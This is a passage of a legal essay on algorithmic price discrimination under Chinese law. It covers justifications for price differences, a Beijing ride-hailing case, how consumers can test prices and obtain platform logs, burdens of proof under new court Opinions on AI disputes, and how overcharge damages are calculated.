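The platform might reply that eight years is a difference in "duration", which the guidelines accept. This argument seems weak, because "duration" better describes the length of a deal, such as a month's stay rather than one night. Even if it also covers the length of a relationship, a long-standing customer usually costs less to serve, because the seller need not advertise to her or check her identity again. That might justify charging her less, but it would hardly justify charging her more.

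### What caused the difference

People's Court Daily describes algorithmic price discrimination with the idiom 看人下菜, which means serving each guest according to who they are. The third question is whether this happened. One way to test it is to change only the customer's profile and keep everything else the same, including the room, the minute and the payment method. If the price changes, the profile caused the difference; otherwise, the cause was demand, cost, a public promotion or chance. An outsider will find this comparison hard to run.

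The written rules are fairly precise about which pricing inputs are suspect. The August 2025 draft of the platform pricing rules, as GMT8 Press summarised it, listed willingness to pay, ability to pay, preferences and habits. Article 15 of the compliance guidelines adds the customer's device, and warns against algorithms that analyse "stickiness" (how unlikely a customer is to leave) or sensitivity to price. All of these are used to estimate how high a price a customer will accept, and none affects the cost of letting a room.

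A customer's history can affect the platform's costs. Suppose a guest cancels one booking in four and each cancellation costs the platform 40 yuan, for an average of 10 yuan per booking. Under the guidelines, the platform could not use the guest's history alone to justify a higher price, but it could use the difference in cost. A surcharge of 10 yuan on that guest's bookings therefore has a basis, but most of a 50 yuan surcharge does not.

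### Whether the buyer knew

Under Article 9, the fourth question can decide the case. The English version forbids different prices "without notifying the consumers", but the Chinese term, 不知情, means that the consumer does not know. A sentence deep in a privacy policy might count as notice, but hardly any buyer will know about it. Since the Chinese text governs, a court should ask what an ordinary buyer would have realised when she paid.

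Bird & Bird reports that the platform pricing rules require platforms and merchants to prominently display their rules for dynamic pricing and promotions. China Daily describes the aim as transparency in "dynamic and differentiated pricing". The agencies evidently expect sellers to keep charging different prices.

How much the seller has to disclose is less clear. A notice that "prices change with demand" does not mention the traveller's booking history. "Prices may vary between users" is closer to adequate, but she cannot tell from it whether her own price is higher or lower as a result. No known rule requires the platform to state next to the price that her past bookings raised it and to let her see the price without them, but if it did both, she would have little basis for a complaint under Article 9.

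A price difference can be unreasonable even if the platform disclosed it. The pricing provision makes no exception for buyers who knew about the difference, and neither does Article 24 of the PIPL. Prighter's *Rules for Handling Personal Information* presents Article 24's transparency requirement and its ban on unreasonable differences as two separate duties, and the second would add nothing if disclosure were enough. Disclosure will probably still help the platform if the buyer could easily have gone elsewhere, but it should help much less if only one app sells the ticket.

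The August 2025 draft banned hidden personal prices only where the seller had no "legitimate reason". The final Article 15 refers back to Article 9, which does not contain that phrase. A platform that conceals a price difference between customers on equal conditions therefore cannot count on a legitimate reason as a defence. A sympathetic court could avoid this result by finding that the conditions were not equal, or that the public already knew about that type of discount.

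### Reasons that a court is likely to accept

If the difference survives the first three questions and the buyer knew about it, or if the court is willing to hear reasons anyway, the platform guidelines supply the main list. They accept:

- different terms that meet the customer's actual needs and follow proper trade custom and industry practice
- offers to new users within a reasonable period
- random transactions under platform rules that are fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory
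- any other reason that the business can prove.

Platforms will want to read each item broadly. "Actual needs" presumably means needs that change what the seller supplies, such as late check-in or a larger order. If it also covered urgency, a platform could charge a parent more for a taxi to the hospital and describe the fare as meeting a need. "Random" should mean the customer's profile did not affect the odds.

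The compliance guidelines are longer, and their list of rejected excuses is more useful than their list of accepted reasons. They accept promotions within a reasonable period, protection of transaction security, and measures necessary for a reasonable business model, among other reasons. They generally reject four common excuses: that competitors do the same, that the practice follows consumer trends, that it keeps market prices stable, and that it preserves the platform's "ecosystem". Rejecting the first excuse is hard to reconcile with accepting "proper" industry practice unless the court asks whether the practice is proper before it asks whether it is common. Otherwise, platforms that all overcharged loyal customers could each defend the practice by pointing to the others.

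A platform cannot rely on its own terms of service either. Sixth Tone's *China Targets the Algorithms That Made Loyal Shoppers Pay More* (2026) reports that on 7 January 2026 regulators announced separate rules on how platforms write and apply their internal rulebooks. Xin's *China tightens oversight of online platform rules, curbs price discrimination* reports that these rules also forbid algorithmic price discrimination between customers who buy under similar conditions.

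### Splitting a gap of 120 yuan

Most price differences have more than one cause, so a court may have to accept part of a gap and reject the rest. Suppose Lin books a hotel room at 8 p.m. for 520 yuan, and Chen books an identical room for the same night at 9 p.m. for 640 yuan. The platform's records show how it reached each price.

| Step | Lin, 8 p.m. | Chen, 9 p.m. | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
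| Public price at 8 p.m. | 560 | 560 | 0 |
| Rise in demand by 9 p.m. | 0 | +30 | 30 |
| New-customer coupon | −40 | 0 | 40 |
| Adjustment for personal profile | 0 | +50 | 50 |
| Price paid | 520 | 640 | 120 |

Demand rose for everybody, so Lin would have paid the extra 30 yuan too if she had waited an hour. The platform advertised the 40-yuan coupon to all new customers. But it added the last 50 yuan because Chen had booked there thirty times and rarely compared prices, and it did not tell him. His history does not make the conditions unequal, and none of the listed reasons applies, so the unreasonable part of the gap is 50 yuan.

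Small changes in the facts would change that figure. If Lin got her coupon because a model predicted that she was about to leave for a rival, rather than because she was new, the coupon also depends on a profile, and the unreasonable part grows to 90 yuan. If instead the platform raised its prices after 8 p.m. by 10 yuan for most customers and by 30 for loyal ones, only 10 yuan of the increase reflects demand, and the unreasonable part becomes 70 yuan.

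The calculation is slightly more complicated if the platform added ten per cent for Chen's profile instead of the fixed 50 yuan. Ten per cent is 56 yuan on the 8 p.m. price but 59 yuan on the 9 p.m. price of 590. The correct figure is 59 yuan, because the question is what Chen himself would have paid at 9 p.m. with a neutral profile.

This method needs a neutral starting price, which a platform that personalises every price may not have. Chen's lawyer would call the 50 yuan a surcharge on him, and the platform would call it a discount that other people got. The label shouldn't affect whether the difference is unreasonable, since Article 9 forbids setting *different* prices and a hidden discount for one customer is also a difference. It matters much more when the court calculates Chen's loss.

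### New-customer discounts and a ride-hailing case in Beijing

The clearest application of these ideas so far is in a lawsuit that a customer surnamed Li lost against two companies in a ride-hailing group. The case appears in *科技法治典型案例集* (2026), a collection of 46 technology cases compiled by the Beijing party committee's office for law-based governance. Li had three accounts on the platform, with different phone numbers but the same verified identity. Li requested quotes for the same trip 48 times, with a notary recording the results, and found consistent differences between the accounts. One showed markedly lower prices, another showed shorter waits, and the platform recommended different types of ride to each.

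Li sued under the Anti-Monopoly Law, arguing that the platform was dominant and had treated customers on equal conditions differently. All three customers were the same person using different accounts. Li asked for an order to stop the practice, a public apology and reasonable costs. The platform answered that the account offered the lower price was new and had a first-ride coupon, and produced internal records showing that the account met the coupon's conditions.

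The court of first instance dismissed the claim because Li had not proved that the conduct restricted competition. The appeal court reached the same result on different grounds. It assumed for the sake of argument that the platform was dominant, and asked whether the differences had a proper reason. It found that the coupon had one, because the SPC's interpretation on antitrust lawsuits allows reasonable discounts on a new user's first transaction. It attributed the small differences in waiting time to ordinary changes in traffic, and found that the order of the recommendations had not really deprived Li of a choice.

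The court treated Li's three accounts as separate customers. It accepted the platform's rule that an account counted as new for the coupon if it had never requested a ride, even though the person using it was a regular customer. The description of the tests as "simulated" suggests that Li only asked for quotes and never requested a ride. If so, the account with the lower quotes stayed new through all 48 tests. A test after Li had used up the coupon would have shown much more about how the platform treats loyal customers.

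In this account, the Beijing Lawyers Association takes Li's side and gives no court, date or prices, so readers can't judge how large the price gap was or whether one coupon could explain all of it. The lawyers doubt that a count of past rides should be the only criterion. They ask whether a platform could use new-customer offers to cover a lasting disadvantage for regular customers, and note that the coupon could justify the price difference but not the waits or the recommendations.

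The judges also referred Li to the Consumer Law and the E-Commerce Law, and warned the platform to take compliance seriously. Li would probably have lost the price claim under Article 9 too, at least if the platform had advertised the coupon. The pricing provision covers "other transaction terms", so it could cover a longer wait, but Li would have to show that the wait depended on the account rather than on traffic.

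New-customer discounts are therefore the safest kind of price difference, within limits. The guidelines require a reasonable period, so a "new customer" price that lasts three years invites suspicion. A returning customer does not strictly qualify. Mr Yang, who went back to a ride app after years away, was not a new user, so the platform would have to defend his coupon as an ordinary promotion. A seller can also disguise a surcharge as a discount. If a room normally costs 500 yuan, the platform may offer it to newcomers for 450. But if it raises the price to 580 for regulars and advertises 500 as a special offer for newcomers, the newcomers get no discount and the regulars pay 80 yuan extra.

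### Member prices, surge pricing, coupons and phone models

Member prices are rarely a problem when the member pays less. Anyone can read the terms and join, and a member who pays 200 yuan a year for ten per cent off has paid for the lower price. Members and non-members are buying under different conditions, and both know why. The objectionable cases are those in which the member pays more, as with Ctrip's overcharged "diamond member", or Mr Wang, whose member discount on a tablet was smaller than the public one. It is hard to think of a proper reason for charging people more because they joined a scheme that promised them savings. A seller might say that the two discounts came from separate promotions, but that would explain only how the difference arose, not why the seller failed to give members the better discount.

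The question with surge pricing is whether everyone faces the same surge. A fare that rises at 6 p.m. because too few drivers are free does not depend on who the passenger is, and the court in Liu Quan's case regarded changes in delivery fees with order volume as normal business. Since April 2026, platforms have also had to display the rules for these price changes. If demand alone sets the fare, two passengers who request the same trip from the same corner in the same minute should see the same price. If one sees a multiplier of 1.3 and the other 1.5, demand cannot be the whole explanation. Emergencies are different because the platform pricing rules prohibit irregular price rises for daily necessities and emergency supplies, whoever the buyer is.

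Coupons issued by predicted willingness to pay are probably the most common of the doubtful practices, and the easiest to hide. Everyone sees a list price of 560 yuan, but a model decides who also gets 50 yuan off, and customers who get no coupon do not know that one exists. The prediction rests on customers' history and habits, and differences in these do not make their conditions unequal. Calling the discount a "promotion" is a weak justification if the seller cannot state the terms on which people qualify. Platforms will be tempted to present such coupons as random, since the guidelines accept random transactions. Suppose the app runs a prize draw for the coupon in which customers who seem likely to leave win 80 per cent of the time and loyal customers 5 per cent. Each result depends partly on chance, but customers' profiles determine their odds, so the first group saves 40 yuan on average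 and the second 2.50.

A coupon that the seller sends to everyone who abandoned a shopping basket is a more borderline case. It depends on the customer's behaviour, and customers can learn to abandon a basket to get it. A court might accept it as an ordinary promotion if the seller published the rule. If the seller didn't, the coupon looks like another way of finding out who will pay full price.

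Prices that vary by phone model are even harder to justify. The compliance guidelines list the customer's device among the data that a dominant platform should not use to set different prices for customers on equal conditions, and a hotel room costs the same to clean whichever phone the guest carries. The seller is most likely treating an expensive phone as a sign of wealth. But a device can also really affect the seller's costs. If an app store on one kind of phone takes 30 per cent of each subscription, a seller who wants to receive 70 yuan has to charge 100 there, but only 70 on its own website. This is a difference in transaction cost, which the guidelines accept, provided that the price difference matches the commission. The seller should still tell buyers about the cheaper option, because Article 9 applies if a court finds that the conditions were the same.

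### Whether personal prices help poorer buyers

A business with no better argument may say that personalised prices help people with less money, and rely on the guidelines' open-ended last item, "any other reason". This argument is worth considering, because most people do not mind student discounts, which Marinova, in a paper published by George Washington University's competition lab, gives as a familiar example of price discrimination. A cinema that charges 60 yuan can fill empty seats by letting students in for 35, and nobody else pays more. An algorithm could offer a similar discount to a cleaner or a pensioner who has no student card.

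If the algorithm works well, personal pricing benefits the poorer buyer little. In the earlier hotel example, if each room costs 200 yuan to provide, personal pricing gets the second traveller a room. But a hotel that knows she will pay at most 300 yuan will charge exactly that, so she is barely better off than if she had not travelled, and the hotel keeps the gain. She clearly benefits only if the hotel underestimates her limit or competition forces the price down.

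Willingness to pay is also a poor measure of wealth. A well-paid student with five booking apps and a free evening looks sensitive to price and gets the coupon, while a nurse who books a taxi in ten seconds after a night shift looks insensitive and pays full fare. Frequent use and dependence may indicate a lack of alternatives better than they indicate wealth. The defence is strongest for a seller who can show that its model gave poorer people lower prices, and weak for a platform whose model simply charged regular customers more.

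Critics also object on grounds of fairness. Li distinguishes two values that a rule on algorithmic discrimination has to combine: individual fairness, which means removing differences in how a seller treats people, and just outcomes, which concern the effect on different groups. A discount for poor customers and a surcharge for loyal ones both violate individual fairness, but the discount serves just outcomes and the surcharge probably does not. Conversely, a model that applies one formula to everybody might still charge older customers more, because they compare fewer prices. The wording of Article 9 fits individual fairness better, since it compares individuals on the same conditions and does not consider whether a group came off worse.

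Of the objections to price differences, secrecy has the firmest basis in the rules. A cinema advertises its student discount because students will not come for a price they have never heard of. A platform that hides its price differences gives up the chance to attract customers this way, which suggests that it mainly wants to stop the people who pay more from noticing. Economists reply that if everybody knew how to qualify for the lower price, rich customers would imitate poor ones, and the seller would have to withdraw it. This is a fair reason to hide the exact formula, but it does not explain why the seller could not disclose that it uses purchase history, or rely on something harder to fake, as a cinema does with student cards.

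The Guangming Daily article *以法治划定算法应用边界 以伦理确立算法向善坐标* (2026) argues that algorithmic price discrimination erodes consumers' trust as well as fair dealing, and that detailed profiles make it harder to see. The loss of trust also harms customers who never overpay. The innkeeper who checks prices on two phones loses time even when both show the same price. If a million customers each spend five minutes on such checks, they lose more than 80,000 hours in total, and the loss doesn't appear in any seller's accounts. People compare prices in any market, but they normally do it to find a cheaper seller, not to check whether one seller is quoting them the same price as everybody else.

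A court could decide a case like the traveller's without settling the economic questions. It could ask the platform to show who received the lower prices, whether those people would otherwise have stayed at home, and why the scheme required her to pay 580 yuan without knowing the reason. If the platform sold the room to her colleague for 500 yuan because his account was new, it could rely on the new-customer rule. But if it added 80 yuan to her price because she always comes back, it could not plausibly claim to have been helping the poor.

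## Proving what the algorithm did

The traveller knows she paid 580 yuan and her colleague paid 500. The platform has everything that could explain the difference: the record of each price request, the model or rule that set the price, the coupons on each account, and the prices other customers saw that evening. Sun considers this imbalance common in AI disputes. Ordinary claimants cannot obtain the parameters and logs, so their rights would mean little if courts rigidly applied the traditional approach to proof.

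By default, Article 67 of the Civil Procedure Law still requires each party to support its own assertions with evidence. If an essential fact remains unclear, the party that had to prove it loses. The SPC's interpretation of that law usually requires a high degree of probability, so a judge who thinks a surcharge is only possible should dismiss the claim. Punitive damages for fraud are harder to win than a refund because the judge must be able to exclude reasonable doubt about the fraud.

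### Comparing two accounts

The traveller first needs a second account that matches hers except in the feature she suspects. Her colleague's new account is a poor match, because the platform can attribute his lower price to a first-booking coupon. The account of a friend who has booked twice in the past two years would be better, since he no longer qualifies for a welcome offer but is not a regular customer.

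Both phones should show the same room for the same night, with the same cancellation terms. One camera should film them side by side, with a clock in view, from the search to the final payment page. A recording that stops at the list price could miss a coupon that the platform applies only at checkout.

If the prices differ, the cause could be the account or the phone. They can separate the two by logging out and swapping phones.

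| Her account, her phone | Her account, his phone | His account, her phone | His account, his phone | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 580 | 500 | 500 | The account |
| 580 | 500 | 580 | 500 | The phone |
| 580 | 500 | 500 | 500 | The two in combination, or a price change during the test |

The last row shows one weakness of the method, which is that two phones can show only two of the four prices at once. The friends should therefore repeat the first pair at the end to check whether the price has changed. The swap can also spoil the test, because the platform may link two accounts that log in on the same phone. If the software treats repeated searches as a sign of strong interest, the test may also raise the price.

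Delay is a bigger problem, because a customer who discovers the difference three weeks after her trip can only test how the platform treats her now. If the platform has since updated its model, equal prices today do not show that it treated her equally then, and unequal prices are only indirect evidence about the earlier booking. She should run the test on the day she becomes suspicious and, if possible, book the room during it, so that the video includes a price she actually paid.

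### Keeping a record that a court will accept

Chinese courts accept electronic data as evidence, and under the SPC's evidence rules a printout taken directly from the data counts as an original. The judge must still decide whether it is genuine. A cropped screenshot is weak evidence because anybody can edit one, and the crop often removes the date or the room terms. The traveller should keep the phone, the unedited video, the order number and the payment record. The platform can hardly dispute the payment because it has the same record.

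A notary can watch the test and certify it. Courts generally accept notarized facts unless the other side has evidence strong enough to overturn them. The customer surnamed Li, whose ride-hailing lawsuit appears in Beijing's collection of technology cases, had a notary record all 48 price requests. But a notary can certify only what appeared on the screens, and the dispute in that case was about the reason for those results. The notary's fee may also be many times the overcharge.

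Blockchain storage is a cheaper option. A service calculates a digital fingerprint of the video and stores the fingerprint on many computers, so any later change to the file can be detected. Earlier changes can't be detected this way. If someone changes 500 to 580 on a screenshot before uploading it, the blockchain stores the fingerprint of the altered version. According to Sun, the Opinions tell judges to focus on whether the data were authentic before they went onto the chain and whether the technical platform is reliable. The SPC's 2021 online litigation rules already contained similar checks. An app that uploads the video during filming leaves much less time for editing.

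Some customers will want an AI agent to collect prices for them, since it could check a thousand rooms overnight. But according to the SPC's official release, the Opinions also deal with improper evidence-gathering by AI. Comparing prices through accounts whose owners have agreed should be safe. If an agent opens accounts in false names or gets around a login barrier, the platform can argue that the results should be excluded, because Chinese courts may not rely on evidence that a party obtained by seriously violating someone else's rights or breaking a legal prohibition.

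### Ruling out time, stock and coupons

An ordinary explanation for a price difference can easily defeat a claim. Liu Quan sued over Meituan delivery fees and lost on appeal in Changsha. The two fees differed by only about one yuan, and because he had placed the orders at different times, the court accepted the company's explanation that its fees vary with order volume.

Either a change in demand or unfair treatment could have produced the gap in his comparison. To tell which, he needed a second order from another account at the same moment, or the company's order volumes for both times. If the higher fee had applied when fewer people were ordering, the company's explanation would have looked doubtful. A claimant with the same facts today should ask for those volumes and the formula used to calculate the fee from them. Without them, the judge can assess only whether the explanation is plausible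 in general, which it usually is for food delivery at mealtimes.

The hotel test avoids the problem of prices changing over time if both phones show the payment page in the same minute. Stock is harder to exclude, because a hotel may have one room left at 500 yuan and several at 580, so whoever searches first sees the cheaper one. The friends can check for this by running several rounds and taking turns to search first. If the second search always produces the higher price, the cause is probably stock or timing, not the account.

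Both friends should also film the page that lists their coupons, including the conditions, before and after the test, because the court in Li's case accepted a first-ride coupon as the explanation for the lower quotes. Customers can't always see a coupon's conditions in advance, and a claimant can't rule out an explanation she doesn't know about. In practice, she can rule out the obvious explanations and then try to make the platform name and prove any other.

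### Getting the platform's records

Before she sues, the traveller can use Article 45 of the PIPL, which gives individuals the right to consult and copy the personal information that a business holds about them. If the reply includes a label such as "low price sensitivity", she has useful evidence. But the platform may send only her contact details and past orders, and argue that a score it calculated is its own work and not her information. The article also does not give her access to other people's prices.

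Once the case is in court, she can ask the judge to order the platform to produce specific documents. The SPC's evidence rules, as revised with effect from May 2020, apply the same procedure to electronic data. She has to apply in writing before the deadline for evidence, identify the document, state what it would prove and why that matters, and explain why she believes the platform has it. A judge can refuse a vague request, so "all data about the algorithm" will probably fail. A better application would list:

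- the log of her price request, including the data that the system used
- the log of her friend's request in the same minute, with his written consent
- the conditions of every coupon that the system applied to either price
- the version of the pricing model or rule in use at that time
- any test in which the platform compared prices for regular and occasional customers.

The friend's consent deals with an objection about his privacy. Trade secrecy is a more serious objection, but under the same rules it mainly affects how the court handles a document. The platform may still have to produce the document, which the parties then examine in private.

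If the platform refuses without good reason to produce the log, the court may draw an adverse inference and accept the other side's account of what it shows. The traveller should therefore state exactly what she believes the log shows, for example that her booking history raised the price from 500 to 580 yuan. If she says only that the algorithm is unfair, the judge has no specific fact to infer. The evidence rules go further if a party destroys a document to stop the other side from using it. The court may then treat as true the fact that the document was meant to prove.

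The word "may" lets judges decline to draw the inference, and they are more likely to do so if the traveller has no test of her own and is using the request to find out whether she has a case. The platform may also say that it never kept the log. Article 62 of the E-Commerce Law partly addresses this by requiring online businesses to provide original contracts and transaction records in a dispute. They are legally responsible if they lose, hide or refuse to hand over those records and the court cannot establish the facts as a result. These records clearly include an order for a 580-yuan room, but they may not include a loyalty score that existed for half a second while the system calculated the price.

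The platform can also delete logs before the court sees them. If it overwrites them after 30 days, the traveller should apply for evidence preservation, a court order that secures evidence at risk of loss. She can apply before filing the lawsuit. Alternatively, she can ask the court to collect evidence that she cannot obtain herself for objective reasons, such as the platform's exclusive control of its servers, but she must still persuade the judge that the logs are relevant.

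### Who has to explain the difference

The general rules divide the facts between the parties roughly as follows. Who proves fault depends on the claim.

| Fact | Who normally has to prove it | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One room had two prices | The consumer | Film of both payment pages |
| An algorithm set the prices | The consumer | The platform's published pricing rules, or its own admission |
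| The customer's profile caused the gap | The consumer | Repeated tests and the platform's logs |
| A coupon, a cost or demand explains the gap | Probably the platform | Coupon conditions, cost records and order volumes |
| The consumer lost money | The consumer | The payment record |

Lawyers will argue mostly about the fourth row. The pricing provision makes "unreasonable" treatment a condition of liability, so a platform can argue that the consumer must prove the lack of any good reason. The consumer can answer that a good reason is a defence for the platform to prove. Under the SPC's interpretation, a party who relies on a legal relationship must prove the facts that create it, and a party who claims that the right is defeated or limited must prove the facts behind that claim. The competition guidelines for platforms support the consumer's argument, since under them, further reasons count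 only if the business can prove them.

The customer also has a practical argument. A price could differ for dozens of innocent reasons, and nobody outside the company can disprove them all. The platform can find out which reason applied by checking a single calculation.

Even if the burden of proof stays with the consumer, the judge can still consider the platform's silence. Suppose the traveller films ten rounds in which her account always shows a higher price than her friend's, and her friend has no coupon. If the platform offers no explanation, the judge may well find it highly probable that the traveller's profile caused the gap. She would then have met her burden by producing better evidence than the platform.

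### What Articles 17 to 20 add

Articles 17 to 20 of the Opinions cover procedure. Article 20 concerns crimes committed with AI and has little to do with overcharging, but the other three affect evidence. According to People's Court Daily, these are needed because the technical nature of AI disputes makes it markedly harder to establish facts and examine evidence.

Much of the Opinions' content repeats the rules above. Sun reports that courts can investigate and preserve evidence that a party cannot collect for objective reasons. Sun also reports that if a party controls electronic data and refuses without good reason to produce it, courts can presume that the other side's assertion is true. Civil judges already had both powers before September 2026. The Opinions may still make judges more willing to use these powers, since the SPC has now recommended them specifically for AI cases.

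According to People's Court Daily, the SPC's judicial committee added tasks to Article 17 that courts "should" perform. Judges should explain the process to the parties and guide them to produce complete and timely evidence on the disputed facts. On technical questions, they should make full use of lay assessors (citizens who sit alongside judges) and several kinds of expert.

The duty to guide the parties could help a consumer without a lawyer more than the adverse inference does. She may have only two screenshots and not know that she can request the platform's log, or that she must do so before a deadline. A judge who follows Article 17 would tell her. But the judge cannot build her case for her, and the platform's lawyer may object if the guidance starts to resemble advice to one side.

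Other rules in this part cover evidence that parties create with technology. Sun writes that when a party relies on AI-generated content, judges should consider how the prompts were designed, how they affected the result, and whether repeated tests give consistent answers. A traveller who asks a chatbot to find a pattern in 300 screenshots should therefore keep her prompts, run the analysis again, and check the figures against the originals. A neutral request to list the price, time and account for each image is much easier to defend than a prompt such as "show that this platform cheats loyal customers".

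The Opinions require parties who use AI to write litigation documents, such as a consumer's complaint, to tell the court and to check that the content is accurate, including that the cited laws exist. The same rules apply to the platform. If it submits an AI-written report on how its pricing model works, the court should examine that report at least as closely as the consumer's spreadsheet.

### Bringing in an expert

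Logs can be useless to a judge who cannot interpret them. For example, a line may record a value of 0.83 for feature 214 and a price multiplier of 1.16. The multiplier raises a price of 500 yuan to 580, but someone still has to find out what feature 214 measures.

The experts in Article 17 have different roles. An appraiser examines a technical question for the court and gives a written opinion. An expert assistant appears for the party that pays them, and the court treats their opinion as that party's own statement. A technical investigator works for the court and helps the judge understand the evidence. Chinese courts have used technical investigators mainly in intellectual property cases. A consumer with little money is probably best off asking for a technical investigator first.

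Rerunning the calculation is the most useful thing an expert could do. The expert would load the version of the model that set the traveller's price, enter the data from her original request, and change only her booking history. If the price falls from 580 to 500 yuan, her history caused the whole 80-yuan difference. If it falls to 550, her history accounts for 30 yuan and the platform still has to explain the other 50. If the model has a random element, the expert would run it many times with each history and compare the average prices.

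Fang expects algorithm audits to help courts gather evidence, and such a rerun would be a small audit of one transaction. The rerun could fail if the platform kept the model but not the number of rooms left that evening, since the price may depend on both, or if its copy of the data is faulty. If the loyalty adjustment sits in a separate coupon system, even a perfect rerun of the main pricing model would show no difference. The expert therefore needs to see the whole path from the search to the payment page.

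Cost is the other obstacle. If an appraisal cost 20,000 yuan, the fee would be 250 times the traveller's 80-yuan loss. The party who bears the burden of proof usually has to apply for the appraisal and advance the fee, and may lose on that point if she does not. A case that needs an appraisal also cannot use the small-claims procedure, the quickest route for a dispute this small. For a single buyer, requesting two logs and one coupon rule often makes more sense than seeking a full examination of the model.

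### A copyright rule without a counterpart for prices

The SPC did write a special rule of proof for disputes over whether AI-generated content infringes copyright, which Legal Daily places in Article 12. The journalist Liu reports that the copyright owner must produce evidence of preliminary facts, including that the defendant's AI generated the content and that it is substantially similar to the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then prove where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model operates, supporting this with scientific theory if necessary.

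Li Jian of the SPC's Third Civil Division explained that AI is complex and opaque and that other people cannot obtain the evidence. The same is true of a pricing algorithm. If the rule applied there, the traveller would prove that the platform quoted two prices for one room in the same minute, and the platform would have to show what data its system used and how it reached each price.

The pricing provision contains no rule of proof. A platform can argue that the SPC omitted one deliberately, since it included such a rule three articles later. The consumer can reply that the omission leaves the ordinary rules on evidence in place.

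The two kinds of dispute also differ in a way that favours the platform. There are fairly few innocent explanations for a model producing an image that closely resembles a protected cartoon character, but similar bookings are sold at different prices every day. Requiring every seller to open its pricing system whenever two customers found they had paid different prices would be expensive, and competitors might use the rule to learn how the system works. A pricing rule modelled on Article 12 would therefore need a stricter first step, such as repeated, simultaneous price comparisons between matched accounts.

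Even without a special rule, a court could combine several tools to put the platform in almost the same position as a developer under Article 12. It can treat the coupon or the surge in demand as a defence that the platform has to prove, order the platform to produce the relevant logs, and draw an adverse inference if it refuses. Under the PIPL, the consumer may also benefit from presumed fault, though she would still have to prove that her data affected the price.

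Each tool leaves the judge a choice, so the traveller has to persuade the judge at each stage, whereas a copyright owner can point to a rule requiring the developer to provide the evidence. Judges also have less freedom than before to reverse the burden of proof openly. The SPC's 2001 evidence rules let a court allocate that burden according to fairness and the parties' ability to produce evidence when no other rule settled the matter, but the revision that took effect in May 2020 dropped that provision. A trial judge who simply announced that the platform must prove its innocence would give it a good ground of appeal. Ordering the platform to produce a named log and drawing a reasoned inference if it refused would be safer.

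### What price tests can show about one buyer

Consumer groups and researchers have tested prices on a larger scale than one customer can. In 2019 the Beijing Consumers Association compared new and regular accounts and found different prices on some platforms. In its accompanying survey, about 88 per cent of respondents thought algorithmic price discrimination was common, and about 57 per cent said they had experienced it. These figures measure what respondents believed, and many of them may have seen an ordinary change in price, as Ms Yang perhaps did.

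In 2021 a team at Fudan University published the results of more than 800 ride-hailing trips in five cities, which had cost about 50,000 yuan. Passengers with Apple phones received an average discount of 2.07 yuan, against 4.12 yuan for other passengers. Apple users were also more likely to end up in a more expensive class of car. The study gave reasonable grounds to suspect that the phone affected the offer, but comparing phones also meant comparing the accounts used on them. If the accounts on the Apple phones had longer or more expensive travel histories, those histories could have caused some of the gap.

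Both projects predate the ban in Article 24 of the PIPL, and platforms have had years to change their systems since. A claimant in 2026 can use them to show that the practice is technically realistic, but not to prove what a platform did recently.

Even a recent and well-designed study of average prices would not show whether a particular customer paid extra. Suppose researchers find that regular customers of a hotel platform pay 12 yuan more on average. Every regular customer might pay 12 yuan extra, or 15 per cent of them might pay 80 yuan extra and the rest nothing. In the second case, a regular customer chosen at random has only a 15 per cent chance of having paid extra, so the study alone falls well short of proving a surcharge to a high degree of probability.

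Platforms can misuse averages in the same way. If 90 per cent of regular customers pay 10 yuan less than newcomers and 10 per cent pay 80 yuan more, regular customers pay one yuan less on average. The platform could truthfully tell the court this even if the traveller was among those who paid 80 yuan more.

Repeated tests on the same accounts can also mislead. Many companies try out prices by assigning each account at random to a group and keeping it there. If the traveller's account is in a more expensive group than her friend's, she will see a higher price in all 20 rounds, even though her loyalty had nothing to do with it. The 20 rounds amount to one comparison between two accounts. The 48 requests in Li's ride-hailing case have the same weakness, because they came from only three accounts.

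Adding accounts to a price test strengthens the evidence more than repeating the test with the same accounts. Suppose five regular and five occasional customers search at the same moment, and the regular customers all see 580 yuan while the others all see 500. If the platform had picked five of the ten accounts at random for the higher price, the chance of picking exactly the five regular customers would be 1 in 252, or about 0.4 per cent. The result is therefore strong evidence that something connected with regular use affected the price, provided the two groups do not also differ in phones, cities or coupons.

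The traveller's best evidence would be such a test combined with the log of her own booking. The test alone might prove only that the platform overcharges other people, while the log would show whether the general pattern applied to her. She may still need the test, because the log alone may not show that the platform treated anyone else better. The test also gives the judge a reason to order the platform to produce the log. If the platform then withholds it, the judge can infer that the pattern applied to her, with the test as independent support.

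## Working out damages and other remedies

Suppose the platform's log shows that the traveller's booking history raised her price from 500 to 580 yuan, and the judge finds the difference unreasonable. In tort she will usually recover her loss of 80 yuan. To get much more, she has to prove fraud. If she does, she would recover a total of either 580 or 1,820 yuan, depending on how the court applies one clause of the Consumer Law.

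### The overcharge and the reference price

Article 1184 of the Civil Code values a loss of property at the market price when the loss occurred, or by another reasonable method. The loss from an overcharge is the price paid minus a reference price, and the parties will argue mostly about which reference price to use. In a hypothetical case, the evidence could support three reference prices.

| Reference price | Amount | Her loss | Weakness |
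|---|---|---|---|
| Her own price with a neutral history | 500 | 80 | Only the platform's records can show it |
| The hotel's own price | 490 | 90 | The hotel may sell direct for less because it pays no commission |
| The average price on the platform that night | 530 | 50 | The average includes other people's surcharges and coupons |

The first measure is the best because it isolates the effect of her profile. The other two are substitutes for when the platform did not keep the records or will not produce them.

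The platform can reply that it could lawfully have charged everybody 580 yuan. On that view the traveller lost nothing, even though her colleague paid 500. A milder version of this argument assumes that the platform would have charged everyone a single price that brought in the same revenue. If half the guests paid 500 and half paid 580, that price is 540 and her loss is 40 yuan. Her loss could therefore be 80, 40 or zero yuan, depending on which price is used for comparison.

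No known Chinese judgment settles the point. A court has good reason to prefer 80 yuan, because the platform actually sold that room for 500 yuan to people without her history, whereas the uniform price is a guess about what it might have charged. The reply is stronger if the neutral price was 580 yuan and the platform gave a few customers a secret discount. The claimant then has to show that she would have received the discount, or at least that she lost a real chance of it.

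Courts have sometimes compensated a lost chance without finding fraud. Jiangnan Tourism Weekly (2025) reports the case of a Mr Sun, who booked three nights for the October holiday through a travel agency and had to change his plans less than three days before leaving. The agency had displayed hotel data without checking it. The Chaoyang District People's Court in Beijing found gross negligence, not fraud, but held that the agency had infringed Mr Sun's right to know. It awarded him 3,503.22 yuan, the full price of the room, partly because he had lost the chance to make sensible arrangements before holiday prices rose.

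The traveller could cite this case if a hidden surcharge led her to miss a cheaper hotel. But she slept in the room she booked, so a court is unlikely to award her the room's full price on the same reasoning.

### Loss, gain or a sum set by the court

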